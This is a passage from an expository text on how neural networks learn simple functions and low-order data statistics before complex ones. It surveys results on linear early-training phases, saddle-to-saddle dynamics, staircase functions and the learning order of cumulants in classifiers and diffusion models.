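(These figures come from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives 0.80 and 0.31 for the first-or-last-five task instead. The appendix looks right: two classifiers that are each correct 58% of the time and make independent errors would give a share of about 0.02.)

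So the early network resembles a linear classifier far more than its accuracy alone would suggest, although a fifth or more of its information is not explained by that classifier. The first-or-last-five result is the least impressive in practice, because the best linear classifier for that task is barely more accurate than chance and the linear phase therefore ends before the network has learned much. Many linear classifiers also do equally well on that task, and Nakkiran and colleagues chose the one that best reproduced the network's outputs at the end of the phase, which favours a high share of explained information.

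They then looked for later stages on the same task. They trained an 18-layer network to over 90% accuracy and compared it during training with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers, trained to copy the finished network. Each small network accounted for nearly all of the large network's performance early in training but not later, and this change came sooner for the shallower ones. The stages were less distinct for the four- and six-layer networks. At the end of its stage, the six-layer network accounted for 0.72 of the large network's performance, compared with 0.40 for a random classifier of equal accuracy. Depth may be an imperfect measure of complexity, and a network trained to copy another may not be the best simple explanation of it.

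### What the network keeps

Nakkiran and colleagues also found that the network keeps its linear part until the end of training. After the first phase, $\mu_Y(F;L)$ levels off near $I(L;Y)$, which is all the information the linear classifier has about the label. The linear classifier's prediction therefore adds almost no information about the label beyond what the network's prediction provides. If the network had gained accuracy by replacing its linear part with something unrelated, the linear classifier would be right on examples that the network now got wrong.

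They prove a version of this for a linear classifier, not a network. In their model, one input coordinate matches the label in all but a fraction $p$ of the examples. Each example also has a second nonzero coordinate, drawn from so many that it is almost unique to that example. The classifier can memorise the exceptions by putting weight on their second coordinates. If training starts near the simple rule of predicting from the first coordinate alone, SGD fits every training example and still classifies a fraction $1-p$ of new examples correctly, because new examples almost never share the coordinates used to memorise the exceptions.

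The starting point also matters in experiments with small nonlinear networks. Nakkiran and colleagues took two networks that each fitted 88% of a noisy training set. One reached this point through 100 steps of SGD, and the other by fitting additional points with random labels. When they trained the second network further, it fitted the training set, but its accuracy on new data did not improve. So a network retains a simple function only if it has learned one first. A later section discusses whether the retained part decides the answer when two cues disagree.

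Nakkiran and colleagues caution that the network itself may be far from linear. They illustrate this by training a network on points that lie almost on a line and are labelled by a linear rule. After a few hundred steps, the network's boundary curves sharply wherever there are no training points. The bird classifier's match with a linear classifier may therefore not extend to a duck on a lawn, which is unlike any of its training photographs.

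### Why the first stage is linear

Nakkiran and colleagues left open what causes the linear stage. *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that this stage occurs in two-layer networks when the inputs are suitably random.

Their argument uses the neural tangent kernel. Take inputs with $d$ coordinates, each of typical size one. Two random inputs are nearly at right angles, so their scaled similarity $u=x\cdot x'/d$ is only about $1/\sqrt d$. The kernel depends mainly on $u$, and because $u$ is small, we can expand it:

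$$K(x,x')\approx h(0)+h'(0)\,u+\tfrac12h''(0)\,u^2+\dots$$

The constant term moves the outputs on all inputs together. The term in $u$ is the kernel of a linear model. Hu and colleagues show that the remaining terms are too small to matter in the early phase, except for some that depend on the input's length $\lVert x\rVert$. Gradient descent on the network therefore produces nearly the same predictions as gradient descent on a linear model. If the second layer is also training, the linear model needs one more feature, which depends on $\lVert x\rVert$.

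The agreement lasts for about $d\log d/\eta$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the inputs vary by similar amounts in every direction, this is long enough for the linear model to get close to its best solution. The timing fits Cao and colleagues' result that each further degree multiplies training time by about $d$, since by then the network has had time to learn functions of degree 1 but not degree 2.

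This theorem applies to far narrower networks than much of the work on the kernel does. When only the first layer trains, the width has to be slightly larger than $d$, and it can be much smaller than the number of examples. For ReLU and similar activations, training the second layer requires a width slightly larger than $d^2$. The network can leave the lazy regime later in training. The theorem requires only that the labels be bounded, so it holds even when a linear model fits them badly.

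The conditions on the inputs are stricter. Their coordinates must be independent after a linear change of variables, and no direction can have a variance that grows with $d$. Photographs don't satisfy this, since large groups of pixels brighten and darken together. Hu and colleagues therefore tested a fully connected network and a convolutional network, each with four hidden layers, on shrunken CIFAR-10 images of cats and horses. For about 1,000 steps, their test losses were almost identical to the linear model's. After that, both networks began to reduce the part of the error that no linear model could. The evidence for deep networks is experimental, backed by a partial result on the kernel of a simple convolutional network.

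### Stages within a linear network

A network that can compute only linear functions helps show why learning might proceed in stages. Its output is $\hat y=W_2W_1x$, the product of two weight matrices and the input. A single matrix could compute the same functions, but gradient descent behaves quite differently with two because they multiply each other, as Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) showed in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

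Suppose that the inputs are whitened, meaning that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The only property of the data that then affects training is the correlation matrix between inputs and outputs. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes:

$$\Sigma_{yx}=\sum_\alpha s_\alpha\,u_\alpha v_\alpha^{\top}.$$

Each mode pairs an input pattern $v_\alpha$ with an output pattern $u_\alpha$, and its strength $s_\alpha$ measures how strongly they occur together. With suitable starting weights, the modes don't interact, and each has just two numbers to learn: a weight $a$ from the input pattern to the hidden layer and a weight $b$ from there to the output pattern. The network has learned the mode when $ab=s$. Gradient descent on the error $\tfrac12(s-ab)^2$ gives

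$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-ab),\qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-ab),$$

where the time constant $\tau$ is one over the learning rate. Each weight's speed is proportional to the other weight, so when both are tiny, neither moves much. If they start equal, they remain equal, and their product $q=ab$ follows

$$\tau\frac{dq}{dt}=2q\,(s-q).$$

This equation describes growth that feeds on itself until it runs out of room. Integrating from the starting value $q_0$ to the halfway point $q=s/2$ gives the time to learn half of the mode:

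$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{q_0}-1\right).$$

The learning time is thus of order $1/s$, up to a logarithmic factor. For example, if $q_0=0.001$ and two modes have strengths 4 and 1, the strong mode is half learned after $\tfrac18\ln 3999\approx1.04$ time constants and the weak one after $\tfrac12\ln 999\approx3.45$.

| Time (in units of $\tau$) | Strong mode learned ($s=4$) | Weak mode learned ($s=1$) | Loss |
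|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.1% | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 0.3% | 8.3 |
| 1.04 | 50% | 0.8% | 2.5 |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 5% | 0.45 |
| 3.45 | 100% | 50% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 0.001 |

The strong mode goes from 10% to 90% learned in about half a time constant. The weak mode doesn't reach 10% until a full time constant later. Smaller starting weights delay both rises but barely change their speed. With $q_0=10^{-6}$, for example, the strong mode is half learned at about 1.9 time constants and the weak mode at about 6.9.

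In a single-layer linear network, by contrast, the weight $w$ for each mode follows $\tau\,dw/dt=s-w$. Every mode therefore closes the same fraction of the gap between $w$ and $s$ per unit of time, whatever its strength $s$, as in the fixed-kernel case. Adding a second layer and starting from small weights is enough to make the network learn strong input–output relationships first.

Saxe and colleagues derived the exact curves for special starting weights, but simulations from small random weights came close to them. A network with tanh activations also behaved similarly on the same task, though they caution that this probably depends on the problem. The task had a tree structure, with broad categories that split into narrower ones. They connect the order in which the network learns the modes to how infants learn broad categories before fine ones.

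The derivation has limited use for predicting which of two cues a network learns first. The number of modes can't exceed the number of outputs, so a bird classifier with a single output score has only one mode when its inputs are whitened, and it would learn background and shape together as parts of that mode. The theory predicts the order in which a network learns different things about its outputs, rather than the order in which it learns alternative cues for a single answer. It also assumes plain gradient descent, and a later section covers Muon, an optimizer that can change the order.

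### The average answer comes before the linear one

Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, describe a stage before the linear one, in which the network gives the best constant answer to every input. For squared error, this answer is the average of the training targets. If each target has a one for the correct class and zeros for the others, the average is the list of class frequencies. Similarly, the network in the earlier bird experiment classified every bird as a landbird before it could tell the birds apart.

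Rubruck and colleagues' explanation extends the work of Saxe and colleagues to networks with bias terms. A bias acts as an extra input that equals one in every training example, so its correlation with the average output builds up over the whole dataset. Rubruck and colleagues prove that in two-layer linear networks the resulting mode is the strongest, so the network learns it fastest. The proof requires a symmetry in the data, namely that the constant pattern is a mode of both the similarities between inputs and the similarities between outputs.

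The outputs of convolutional networks also moved towards the average before they began to differ between inputs. This happened even without bias terms, because digit images resemble each other enough to have the same effect. When Rubruck and colleagues placed each digit class in its own region of a larger image, which removed the correlations between classes, the networks no longer moved towards the average first. The researchers also trained people over three days to match planets with plants, and found signs of the same early reliance on average frequencies. The cause may be different in people, since the experiment can't separate the effect of the learner from the effect of correlated stimuli.

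### Plateaus, drops and saddles

In the worked example, the gradient is exactly zero at $a=b=0$. This point is a saddle, because the loss falls if both weights move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they move with opposite signs. Training starts close to it and leaves slowly, which explains the initial wait. When the network has learned the strong mode and the weak one is still near zero, it is close to a second saddle. There, the gradient for the strong mode has vanished because no error is left in that mode, and the gradient for the weak mode is tiny because its weights are tiny. The loss levels off near 0.5 until the weak mode grows. Linear networks have no local minima other than the best solutions, as Saxe and colleagues note, so a plateau here always means that training is near a saddle, which it can escape.

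*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) extends this account beyond linear networks. It treats a layer as a sum of interchangeable units. These are neurons in an ordinary layer and kernels (small filters that slide over the image) in a convolutional layer. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the units are attention heads, which combine information from different positions in the input.

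Their first theorem is that the solutions of a narrow network remain stationary points in a wider one. Suppose a network with two units has reached its best solution, and we add a third unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. For most common units, this doesn't change the output, and the gradient for the new unit's incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weights, and vice versa. Both gradients are therefore zero, so the new weights stay at zero. If three units could do better than two, this point is usually a saddle. A wide network thus contains a nested series of saddles, with one set for every smaller width.

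Another theorem concerns paths between saddles along which the network behaves like a narrower one. Units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as a single unit. In this account, complexity is the minimum number of units needed to represent the current function. For linear networks this is the rank of the overall matrix, and for ReLU networks it is related to the number of kinks in the function.

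Both theorems apply to general architectures, including deep ones. They establish that the saddles and paths exist, but not that training follows them. Zhang and colleagues address training by analysing two-layer networks with small starting weights, partly through approximate arguments, and find two mechanisms that separate the stages. In linear networks, the separation comes from the data, because stronger modes grow faster across all units at once. In a simplified form of attention, it comes from the starting weights, because each unit's growth rate increases with its size. The simplest equation of this kind is $dv/dt=v^2$. If one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009, the second is still at about 0.08 when the first reaches 1.

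Zhang and colleagues tested the two mechanisms' different predictions in simulations. Adding units shortened the plateaus in the attention model but hardly affected the linear network. Making all modes equally strong removed every plateau except the first in the linear network, but only shortened the plateaus in the attention model. Larger random starting weights shortened the plateaus in both, because training began further from the special paths.

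Zhang and colleagues expect that tanh networks with small starting weights generally lack the full sequence. The units in these networks align early in training, but units whose weights are merely proportional don't combine into a single tanh unit, so nothing guides the network towards the next saddle. The researchers saw plateaus and drops in simulations of many deep networks, but they offer only a conjecture about how deep networks behave in general.

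Proofs for ReLU networks cover narrower settings. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) gives one for two-layer networks when all training inputs are orthogonal to each other. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, cover only the first step of the sequence, in which deep networks leave the saddle at zero. They prove that along the best escape direction, each of the deeper weight matrices has one dominant component, which in layer $\ell$ is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times as large as any other.

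### Functions that a network can build up term by term

The stages described so far depend on the strength of each component or the size of the starting weights. For functions of many bits, how hard a component is to learn can also depend on what else the target function contains.

Let the input be $d$ random bits, each $+1$ or $-1$, and let the answer depend on only four of them. The network isn't told which four. Compare two targets:

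$$\text{staircase: } z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3+z_1z_2z_3z_4,\qquad \text{parity: } z_1z_2z_3z_4.$$

With bits written as $\pm1$, the parity function mentioned earlier is a product of bits, and the staircase is that product plus three other terms. A method with a fixed kernel needs about $d^4$ examples to learn either one. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, proved that a two-layer network trained by SGD can learn the staircase from a number of examples proportional to $d$, even though it has more terms, but can't learn the parity from that many.

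The difference comes from how a hidden unit learns the relevant bits. Let $w_i$ be its weight on bit $i$, and $\sigma$ its activation function. At the start, when the network's output is negligible, gradient descent changes $w_i$ in proportion to the average of $y\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,z_i$, where $y$ is the target. The staircase's term $z_1$ has a strong effect on $w_1$ from the start, because $z_1\cdot z_1=1$. For $w_2$, the term $z_1z_2$ contributes the average of $z_1\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)$, which is zero while $w_1$ is zero but generally nonzero once the unit has learned the first bit. In the same way, the unit can learn the third bit after the second, and the fourth after the third.

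For the parity, gradient descent changes $w_4$ in proportion to the average of $z_1z_2z_3\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)$, which is negligible until the unit responds to the other three bits. The same is true of the weights on those bits. At the start, the only signal comes from the small random initial weights. Each is about $1/\sqrt d$, so the product of three of them is about $d^{-3/2}$, or 0.001 for $d=100$. The noise from individual examples is around a thousand times larger, and averaging it away takes roughly a million examples.

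In general, a network of this kind can learn a target from about $d$ examples only if we can order the target's terms so that each one introduces at most one new bit. This condition is also almost sufficient. The exceptions are targets with special symmetries, such as $z_1+z_2+z_1z_3+z_2z_4$, where the network can't learn which of the last two bits is multiplied by which of the first two. The proof covers very wide two-layer networks that train on new examples at every step and whose weights move substantially during training.

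Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, turn the condition into a number called the leap. It is the largest number of new bits introduced in any one step when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The staircase has leap 1 and the parity has leap 4. They conjecture that learning a target of leap $k$ takes about $d^{k-1}$ steps, or $d$ steps if $k$ is 1. With 100 input bits, that is on the order of a hundred steps for the staircase and a million for the parity. Adding $z_1z_2$ to the parity reduces its leap to 2 and the conjectured number of steps from about $d^3$ to about $d$, so a more complicated target can be much faster to learn.

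The leap also predicts how long each plateau lasts. In one experiment with 100 bits, the target was the sum of $z_1$ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 bits. The loss fell in four stages. The network learned $z_1$ after roughly $d$ steps. The next two terms took on the order of $d^3$ steps, and the last, which adds five new bits, took on the order of $d^4$. Abbe and colleagues interpret each plateau as time the network spends near a saddle while it searches for the next group of bits.

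The conjecture concerns general fully connected networks and ordinary SGD. The proof covers only two-layer networks with smooth activations, Gaussian inputs instead of bits, and a particular family of polynomials. It also requires a modified training procedure that trains one layer after the other and limits the weights of the first. Proving the predicted length of each plateau also requires the leaps to grow as training proceeds and the step size to change between leaps, although the networks in the experiments followed the prediction with a constant step size.

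## Averages before correlations before finer statistics

The staircase and parity results concern the function that a network has to learn, while Refinetti and colleagues asked which properties of the inputs a network uses at each stage of training. They conjecture that any parametric model trained with SGD to classify its inputs starts with their low-order statistics and adds increasingly high-order ones as training continues. They call this the distributional simplicity bias.

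The statistics in question are moments, which are averages of products of input values, and the order is the number of values in the product. A high-order moment partly repeats what the lower ones already imply, and a cumulant is what remains after subtracting that part. The second cumulant is the covariance. For a single variable $x$ that is distributed symmetrically around zero, the third cumulant vanishes and the fourth is

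$$\kappa_4=\mathbb E[x^4]-3\,\mathbb E[x^2]^2,$$

where $\mathbb E$ stands for the average. For a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) this is exactly zero, as are all other cumulants beyond the second. Gaussian data therefore have a mean, a covariance and no other structure, which makes them useful for testing the conjecture.

### A single neuron, one order at a time

Refinetti and colleagues derived the sequence for the perceptron described earlier. Each class fills a rectangle in the plane of the first two coordinates. The class means differ in both, but only the second coordinate separates the classes perfectly. The remaining coordinates are Gaussian noise.

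The perceptron computes a weighted sum $\lambda=w\cdot x$ and passes it through an S-shaped function $\sigma$. The labels are $y=\pm1$, the classes are equally common, and the inputs average to zero. Gradient descent on the squared error then moves the weights at the rate

$$\tau\frac{dw}{dt}=\mathbb E\big[(y-\sigma(\lambda))\,\sigma'(\lambda)\,x\big],$$

where $\tau$ is a time constant. We can replace $\sigma$ with its power series and sort the terms by how many factors of $w$ they contain. Each additional factor brings in statistics of the next order.

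The term with no factor of $w$ is proportional to $\mathbb E[yx]=m/2$, where $m=\mu_+-\mu_-$ is the difference between the class means. By itself, this term would make the weights grow forever in the direction of $m$. The resulting classifier gives weight to every coordinate in which the class means differ, however much that coordinate varies.

The term with one factor of $w$ contains the second moments $C=\mathbb E[xx^\top]$ and stops the growth at the point where $Cw$ is proportional to $m$. It isn't obvious how $C$ helps to separate the classes, since it averages over both of them. But it splits into two parts:

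$$C=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac14mm^\top,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the sum of the covariances within each class. Whatever $w$ is, $mm^\top w$ points along $m$, so $\Sigma w$ must point along $m$ too. This gives

$$w_1\propto\Sigma^{-1}m,$$

which is Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard method in statistics. Suppose that the class means differ by 1 in each of two independent coordinates, and that within each class the variance is 4 in one coordinate and 1 in the other. A classifier based on $m$ alone weights them equally. Fisher's gives the noisier coordinate a quarter of the weight, which for Gaussian classes raises accuracy from 67% to 71%.

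Terms with two factors of $w$ add no new information for this dataset, because the third moments they contain follow from the means and covariances. Terms with three factors contain fourth moments, and these do add something. After removing everything that the means and covariances imply, Refinetti and colleagues are left with the fourth cumulant within the classes. Treating it as small, they find that it shifts the weights by an amount

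$$\Delta w\propto-\Sigma^{-1}\kappa_4(w_1,w_1,w_1),$$

where the $i$th entry of $\kappa_4(w,w,w)$ is the sum of $\kappa_{ijkl}w_jw_kw_l$ over $j$, $k$ and $l$.

A uniform distribution has sharp edges and no tails, so its fourth cumulant is negative and the shift strengthens the existing weights. If the sides of the rectangles are parallel to the axes, the formula increases each weight by a fraction of itself proportional to $m_i^2/s_i^2$, where $s_i$ is the spread of coordinate $i$ within a class. This favours coordinates in which the rectangles are far apart relative to their width, such as the second. Gaussians with the same covariance would have overlapping tails, and the first coordinate would still help classify points in the overlap.

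In simulations, the perceptron's weights first aligned with $m$, then turned towards Fisher's discriminant, and finally towards the best boundary. When Refinetti and colleagues replaced the cumulant in the formula with the plain fourth moment, the correction pointed in the wrong direction.

### Training on substitute data

This derivation doesn't extend easily even to two-layer networks, but it suggests an experiment that works for any network. If a network uses only means and covariances at first, replacing its training data with Gaussian data that has the same means and covariances should not change early training.

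Refinetti and colleagues trained one copy of the perceptron on the rectangles, one on Gaussians with the same means and covariances as the rectangles, and one on round Gaussians with only the same means. When tested on the rectangles, all three began with the same error. The copy trained on round Gaussians levelled off first, at the accuracy of the classifier based on $m$. The copy trained on Gaussians with matching covariances levelled off at the accuracy of Fisher's discriminant, and the copy trained on the rectangles reached zero error.

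They then did the same with CIFAR-10 and ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network. One substitute training set contained samples from ten Gaussians, each with the mean and covariance of one class. These samples look like coloured noise. Another contained images from ten generative adversarial networks (GANs), each trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The last contained images from a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it step by step. Every ResNet18 started from the same weights and was tested on real CIFAR-10 images.

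| Substitute training set | What it reproduces | Steps for which accuracy matched normal training |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussians | Mean and covariance of each class | about 50 |
| GAN images | Also some higher-order structure | about 1,000 |
| Diffusion-model images | Higher-order structure more accurately | about 2,000 |

With 128 images per step, the network saw 6,400 images before the missing higher-order statistics affected its accuracy. The whole sequence is over within 2,000 steps, or about five of the 200 epochs.

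This experiment can't test the conjecture's prediction that networks learn third-order statistics before fourth-order ones. That would require images with the right third cumulants and no higher ones. No such distribution exists, because a theorem shows that any distribution with a nonzero cumulant beyond the second has infinitely many of them. The GAN and diffusion datasets therefore differ in overall realism, not in the order at which their statistics stop being accurate.

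The network trained on GAN images kept up with normal training for about 1,000 steps, even though the third and fourth cumulants of those images are presumably somewhat wrong. If the network had used these cumulants in full, it should have departed from normal training soon after step 50. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that only part of each cumulant affects the network at that stage.

The same sequence appeared in a two-layer network, two other convolutional networks, a vision transformer and a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet. The two-layer network eventually did better on real images when trained on Gaussians than when trained on GAN images. For such a simple network, an accurate covariance seems to matter more than approximate higher-order structure.

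Another experiment rules out the possibility that networks depart from the Gaussian version because they use the means and covariances of subgroups within each class, rather than higher-order statistics. Refinetti and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, putting birds with ships, for example, because both usually have a blue background. They then built one substitute dataset with a single Gaussian per group and another with a Gaussian for each original class. Training on either dataset matched normal training for the same number of steps, so adding subgroups did not delay the departure.

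They did not test ImageNet, which would require a separate generative model for each of its 1,000 classes.

### Editing the test images instead

Two networks can have the same accuracy for different reasons, so the substitute datasets give only indirect evidence about what the normally trained network uses. Belrose and colleagues instead trained networks only on real images and ran the checkpoints on altered ones. In the two tests outlined at the start, they gave an image the low-order statistics of another class or removed its higher-order statistics.

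For the first test, they used a formula from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while moving each point as little as possible. If classes $A$ and $B$ have means $\mu_A,\mu_B$ and covariances $\Sigma_A,\Sigma_B$, the map is

$$T(x)=M(x-\mu_A)+\mu_B,\qquad M=\Sigma_A^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_A^{1/2}\Sigma_B\Sigma_A^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_A^{-1/2}.$$

For example, applying it to CIFAR-10 aeroplanes produces images with the mean and covariance of the truck class, though the aeroplane may still be visible.

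Belrose and colleagues counted how often a network assigned such an image to the target class, here truck. With ten classes, random guessing would give a rate of 10%, and a network that recognised the aeroplane would score well below that. The rate for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, reached over 40% at step 1,024 of 65,536. With a simpler edit that changed mainly first-order statistics, the rate peaked at step 512. Afterwards the networks became less sensitive to both edits, and the rate often fell below 10%.

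The second test used random images that matched the low-order statistics of real images. Accuracy peaked earlier and lower on images that matched only the first-order statistics than on images that also matched the covariances. On some datasets, some networks early in training did better on images with statistically independent pixels than on real images.

A score of 40% is far above chance, but even at the peak these networks assigned more than half of the edited images to some other class. Low-order statistics strongly influenced the networks' answers without fully determining them. The step numbers can't be compared directly with those of Refinetti and colleagues, because step 50 in their experiment is when higher-order statistics begin to help, while step 1,024 in the experiment by Belrose and colleagues is when low-order statistics have the most influence. Belrose and colleagues also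 raised the learning rate gradually over the first 2,000 steps, so it was still well below its maximum at step 1,024.

Model size had very little effect on the curves. The test covered five sizes of ConvNeXt and five of Swin, a type of vision transformer, but the largest Swin model had only 49 million parameters.

The dataset mattered more. On photographs of house numbers, no network did better than chance on the first-order synthetic images, probably because the digits come in so many colours and fonts that average brightness barely helps identify them. On MNIST, the later loss of sensitivity was slight, because random images with the right means and covariances already look like digits. On a dataset of larger images, accuracy on the second-order images peaked lower, which may mean that networks start to use higher-order statistics sooner when the inputs have more pixels.

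Like the photograph of a duck on a lawn, the edited images contain cues for two classes, in this case the target class and the original class. Networks often followed the low-order cues early in training and usually didn't later, so a network doesn't always keep relying on what it learned first. However, the means and covariances of CIFAR-10 images only partly determine the label, so the networks still made errors after learning to use them, and those errors drove further learning. In the bird example, the background predicts every training label, so there might be no such errors.

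### Does a Taylor expansion explain the order?

Belrose and colleagues also offer a reason to expect the order. Take a fixed network and write its loss on an input $x$ as a power series around the average input $\mu$. Averaging over the data gives

$$\mathbb E[L(x)]=\sum_\alpha\frac{\partial^\alpha L(\mu)}{\alpha!}\;\mathbb E\big[(x-\mu)^\alpha\big].$$

Each $\alpha$ specifies a product of coordinates, such as pixel 3 times pixel 7 squared. The last factor is a moment of the data, and the fraction measures how strongly the network's loss responds to that product. If the first few orders account for nearly all of the loss, the data affects the loss almost entirely through its low-order moments.

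This equation is sound for smooth networks whose series converges. ReLU networks are not smooth, but smooth networks can approximate them arbitrarily closely. The next step is to argue that the high-order terms are tiny before training. With pixel values between 0 and 1, moments shrink as the order rises, and although the number of moments grows, the factorial in the denominator grows faster. This is plausible, but the estimate of how fast the moments shrink assumes independent pixels, and neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated.

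The next step in the argument is only suggestive. Training changes the derivatives of the loss and can make the high-order terms large. Belrose and colleagues write that it "seems natural to suppose" that the terms become important roughly in order, the second before the third and so on. The expansion doesn't imply this order, because it describes a network at one moment and doesn't include gradient descent. They add in a footnote that the low-order terms account for most of the loss at the start, so gradient descent may act on them first. But the network in the sine-wave experiment learned the largest component last, so larger components aren't necessarily learned sooner.

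### Why higher-order statistics take so many examples

A better explanation comes from counting how many examples gradient descent needs to find a signal of a given order. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) does this for images, treating each image as a sum of waves with amplitudes and phases. If a pattern is equally likely to appear anywhere in the image, the amplitudes determine all correlations between pairs of pixels, and the higher-order correlations depend on the phases. Edges, for instance, form where many waves line up. When Ricci and colleagues combined the phases of a bird photograph with the amplitudes of a snake photograph, the result looked like a noisy picture of the bird.

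Researchers trained a small two-layer network to distinguish patches of cotton from patches of lace, and tested it on ordinary patches and on patches with phases swapped between the classes. Early in training, the network did about equally well on both, so it was using amplitudes. Later it got worse on the swapped patches, which shows that it had begun to use phases. This order is separate from spectral bias because it concerns amplitude and phase at any frequency.

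To measure how hard it is to learn from phases alone, Ricci and colleagues built an artificial task with $N$ input values. One class is Gaussian noise. The other has the same mean and covariance, but they altered the phase of one wave so that the classes first differ in their fourth-order cumulants. All waves have the same average strength. A single neuron trains on a new example at every step.

We can estimate the number of steps by weighing signal against noise, as with the parity function. Let $a$ be the overlap between the neuron's weights and the direction that carries the signal, which is about $1/\sqrt N$ at the start. If the classes first differ in statistics of order $k$, the useful part of the loss is proportional to $a^k$, and the useful part of the gradient to $a^{k-1}$, or about $N^{-(k-1)/2}$. It outweighs the noise from individual examples once the number of examples $n$ satisfies

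$$n>N^{k-1}.$$

A difference in covariance ($k=2$) takes about $N$ examples, and a difference in fourth-order cumulants takes about $N^3$. For a 32-by-32-pixel image, that is roughly a thousand examples compared with a billion.

Ricci and colleagues prove this for the fourth-order case. The neuron's overlap with the signal stays near zero after far fewer than $N^3$ steps, but the neuron finds the signal after far more than $N^3\log^2N$ steps if the learning rate is suitable.

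### Why real images are easier

If this bound applied to photographs, networks would hardly ever learn to recognise shapes. A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs processes ten million images, 1% of the billion in the estimate. But in the cotton-and-lace experiment, the network began to use phases soon after it began to use amplitudes.

Ricci and colleagues attribute the difference to the spectrum of natural images, in which amplitudes fall roughly in proportion to one over the frequency. They tested this by altering the textures in two ways, both of which left only the phases to distinguish the classes. When they set all amplitudes to one, learning started much later. When they gave both classes the same natural amplitudes, the network learned considerably faster than with flat amplitudes. A ResNet18 gave the same result on CIFAR-100 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet. So a natural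 spectrum helps a network learn from phases even when the spectrum contains no information about the class.

The reason is that strong waves amplify the signal. Let $v$ be the variance of the wave whose phase carries the information. The useful part of the loss is then about $v^2a^4$. With a flat spectrum, $v=1$ and the useful part is $1/N^2$ at the start of training. If $v$ is about $\sqrt N$, the useful part is $1/N$, as large as a signal in the covariance would be. Ricci and colleagues conjecture that the neuron then needs only slightly more than $N$ examples. They have not proved this, because they did not fully calculate the effect of the noise.

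In a simulation with $N=300$ and six strong waves, the neuron first aligned with all six after about $10^5$ steps, although only one was useful. The loss began to fall as the neuron dropped the other five, after about $10^6$ steps, which is well below $N^3$ (27 million). The amplification works only if the informative wave is strong, so information in the phases of faint, fine detail should remain slow to learn.

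*Sliding down the stairs* (2024) describes another way low-order statistics can speed up the learning of higher-order ones. The inputs contain two hidden patterns, one visible in the covariance and the other only in higher-order cumulants. If the strengths of the patterns vary independently across examples, a neuron can't find the higher-order pattern with $d^3$ examples or fewer, where $d$ is the number of input values. If the strengths are positively correlated, even weakly, about $d\log^2d$ examples are enough to find both. A neuron that has found the first pattern responds more strongly to examples where the second is strong, which gives gradient descent a direction to follow. The staircase function was easier to learn than parity for a similar reason.

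### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to predict the noise added to images so that it can remove it. It trains without class labels, so the conjecture of Refinetti and colleagues doesn't directly cover it. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, nevertheless found the same order. They trained a U-Net, the usual convolutional network for this purpose, on greyscale CIFAR-10 images and tested how well it removed noise from real images and from Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance. It did equally well on both for about 1,000 training steps, then did better on real images, so it had begun to use higher-order statistics. They saw the same sequence on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs.

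In the theory of Bardone and colleagues, a single-neuron denoiser again needs about $d$ examples to learn the covariance (up to a logarithmic factor) and at least $d^3$ to learn the fourth cumulant, unless the hidden patterns are correlated. The U-Net began to use higher-order statistics after about 1,000 steps of 100 images each, or $10^5$ images, while $d^3$ is about $10^9$. They acknowledge that even a bound of $d^2$, which other algorithms might achieve, would not account for such a quick transition. They suspect that the difference arises because the theory completely isolates the higher-order statistics, which are not fully isolated in real images.

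The theory is also idealised in that it keeps the length of the neuron's weight vector fixed. Without this constraint, the single neuron's weights shrink to zero for several common activation functions, and the neuron learns nothing. Wider networks avoided this in the experiments.

Networks may also learn some parts of the covariance before others. In *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*, Wang and Pehlevan (2025) solved the training of linear denoisers exactly. The covariance splits into modes, each a pattern of pixels that vary together. The time a model takes to reproduce a mode's variance $\lambda$ is roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$, so a mode with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long. In photographs of faces, the modes with large variance are broad features such as the outline of the head, and those with small variance are fine details.

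A fully connected network trained on faces followed this order, but its learning time depended less steeply on variance. For modes whose variance had to rise during training, the time grew as $\lambda^{-0.48}$, so a mode with a tenth of the variance took about three times as long to learn. In a convolutional U-Net, all of these modes emerged together. Wang and Pehlevan think that small convolutional filters tie many modes together, so the network learns them as a unit. Networks with 4 channels (filters per layer) still showed the order, while networks with 128 learned the modes almost simultaneously. Convolutional diffusion models can therefore learn the covariance before higher-order statistics without learning the covariance itself in any clear order.

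Learning modes with large variance first can make a model seem to have learned more than it has. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) compares linear generative models trained on separate parts of CelebA. The models recovered much of the structure from only a few images because the low-frequency modes have large variance. But this mainly reflects the spectrum that natural images share, rather than structure specific to faces.

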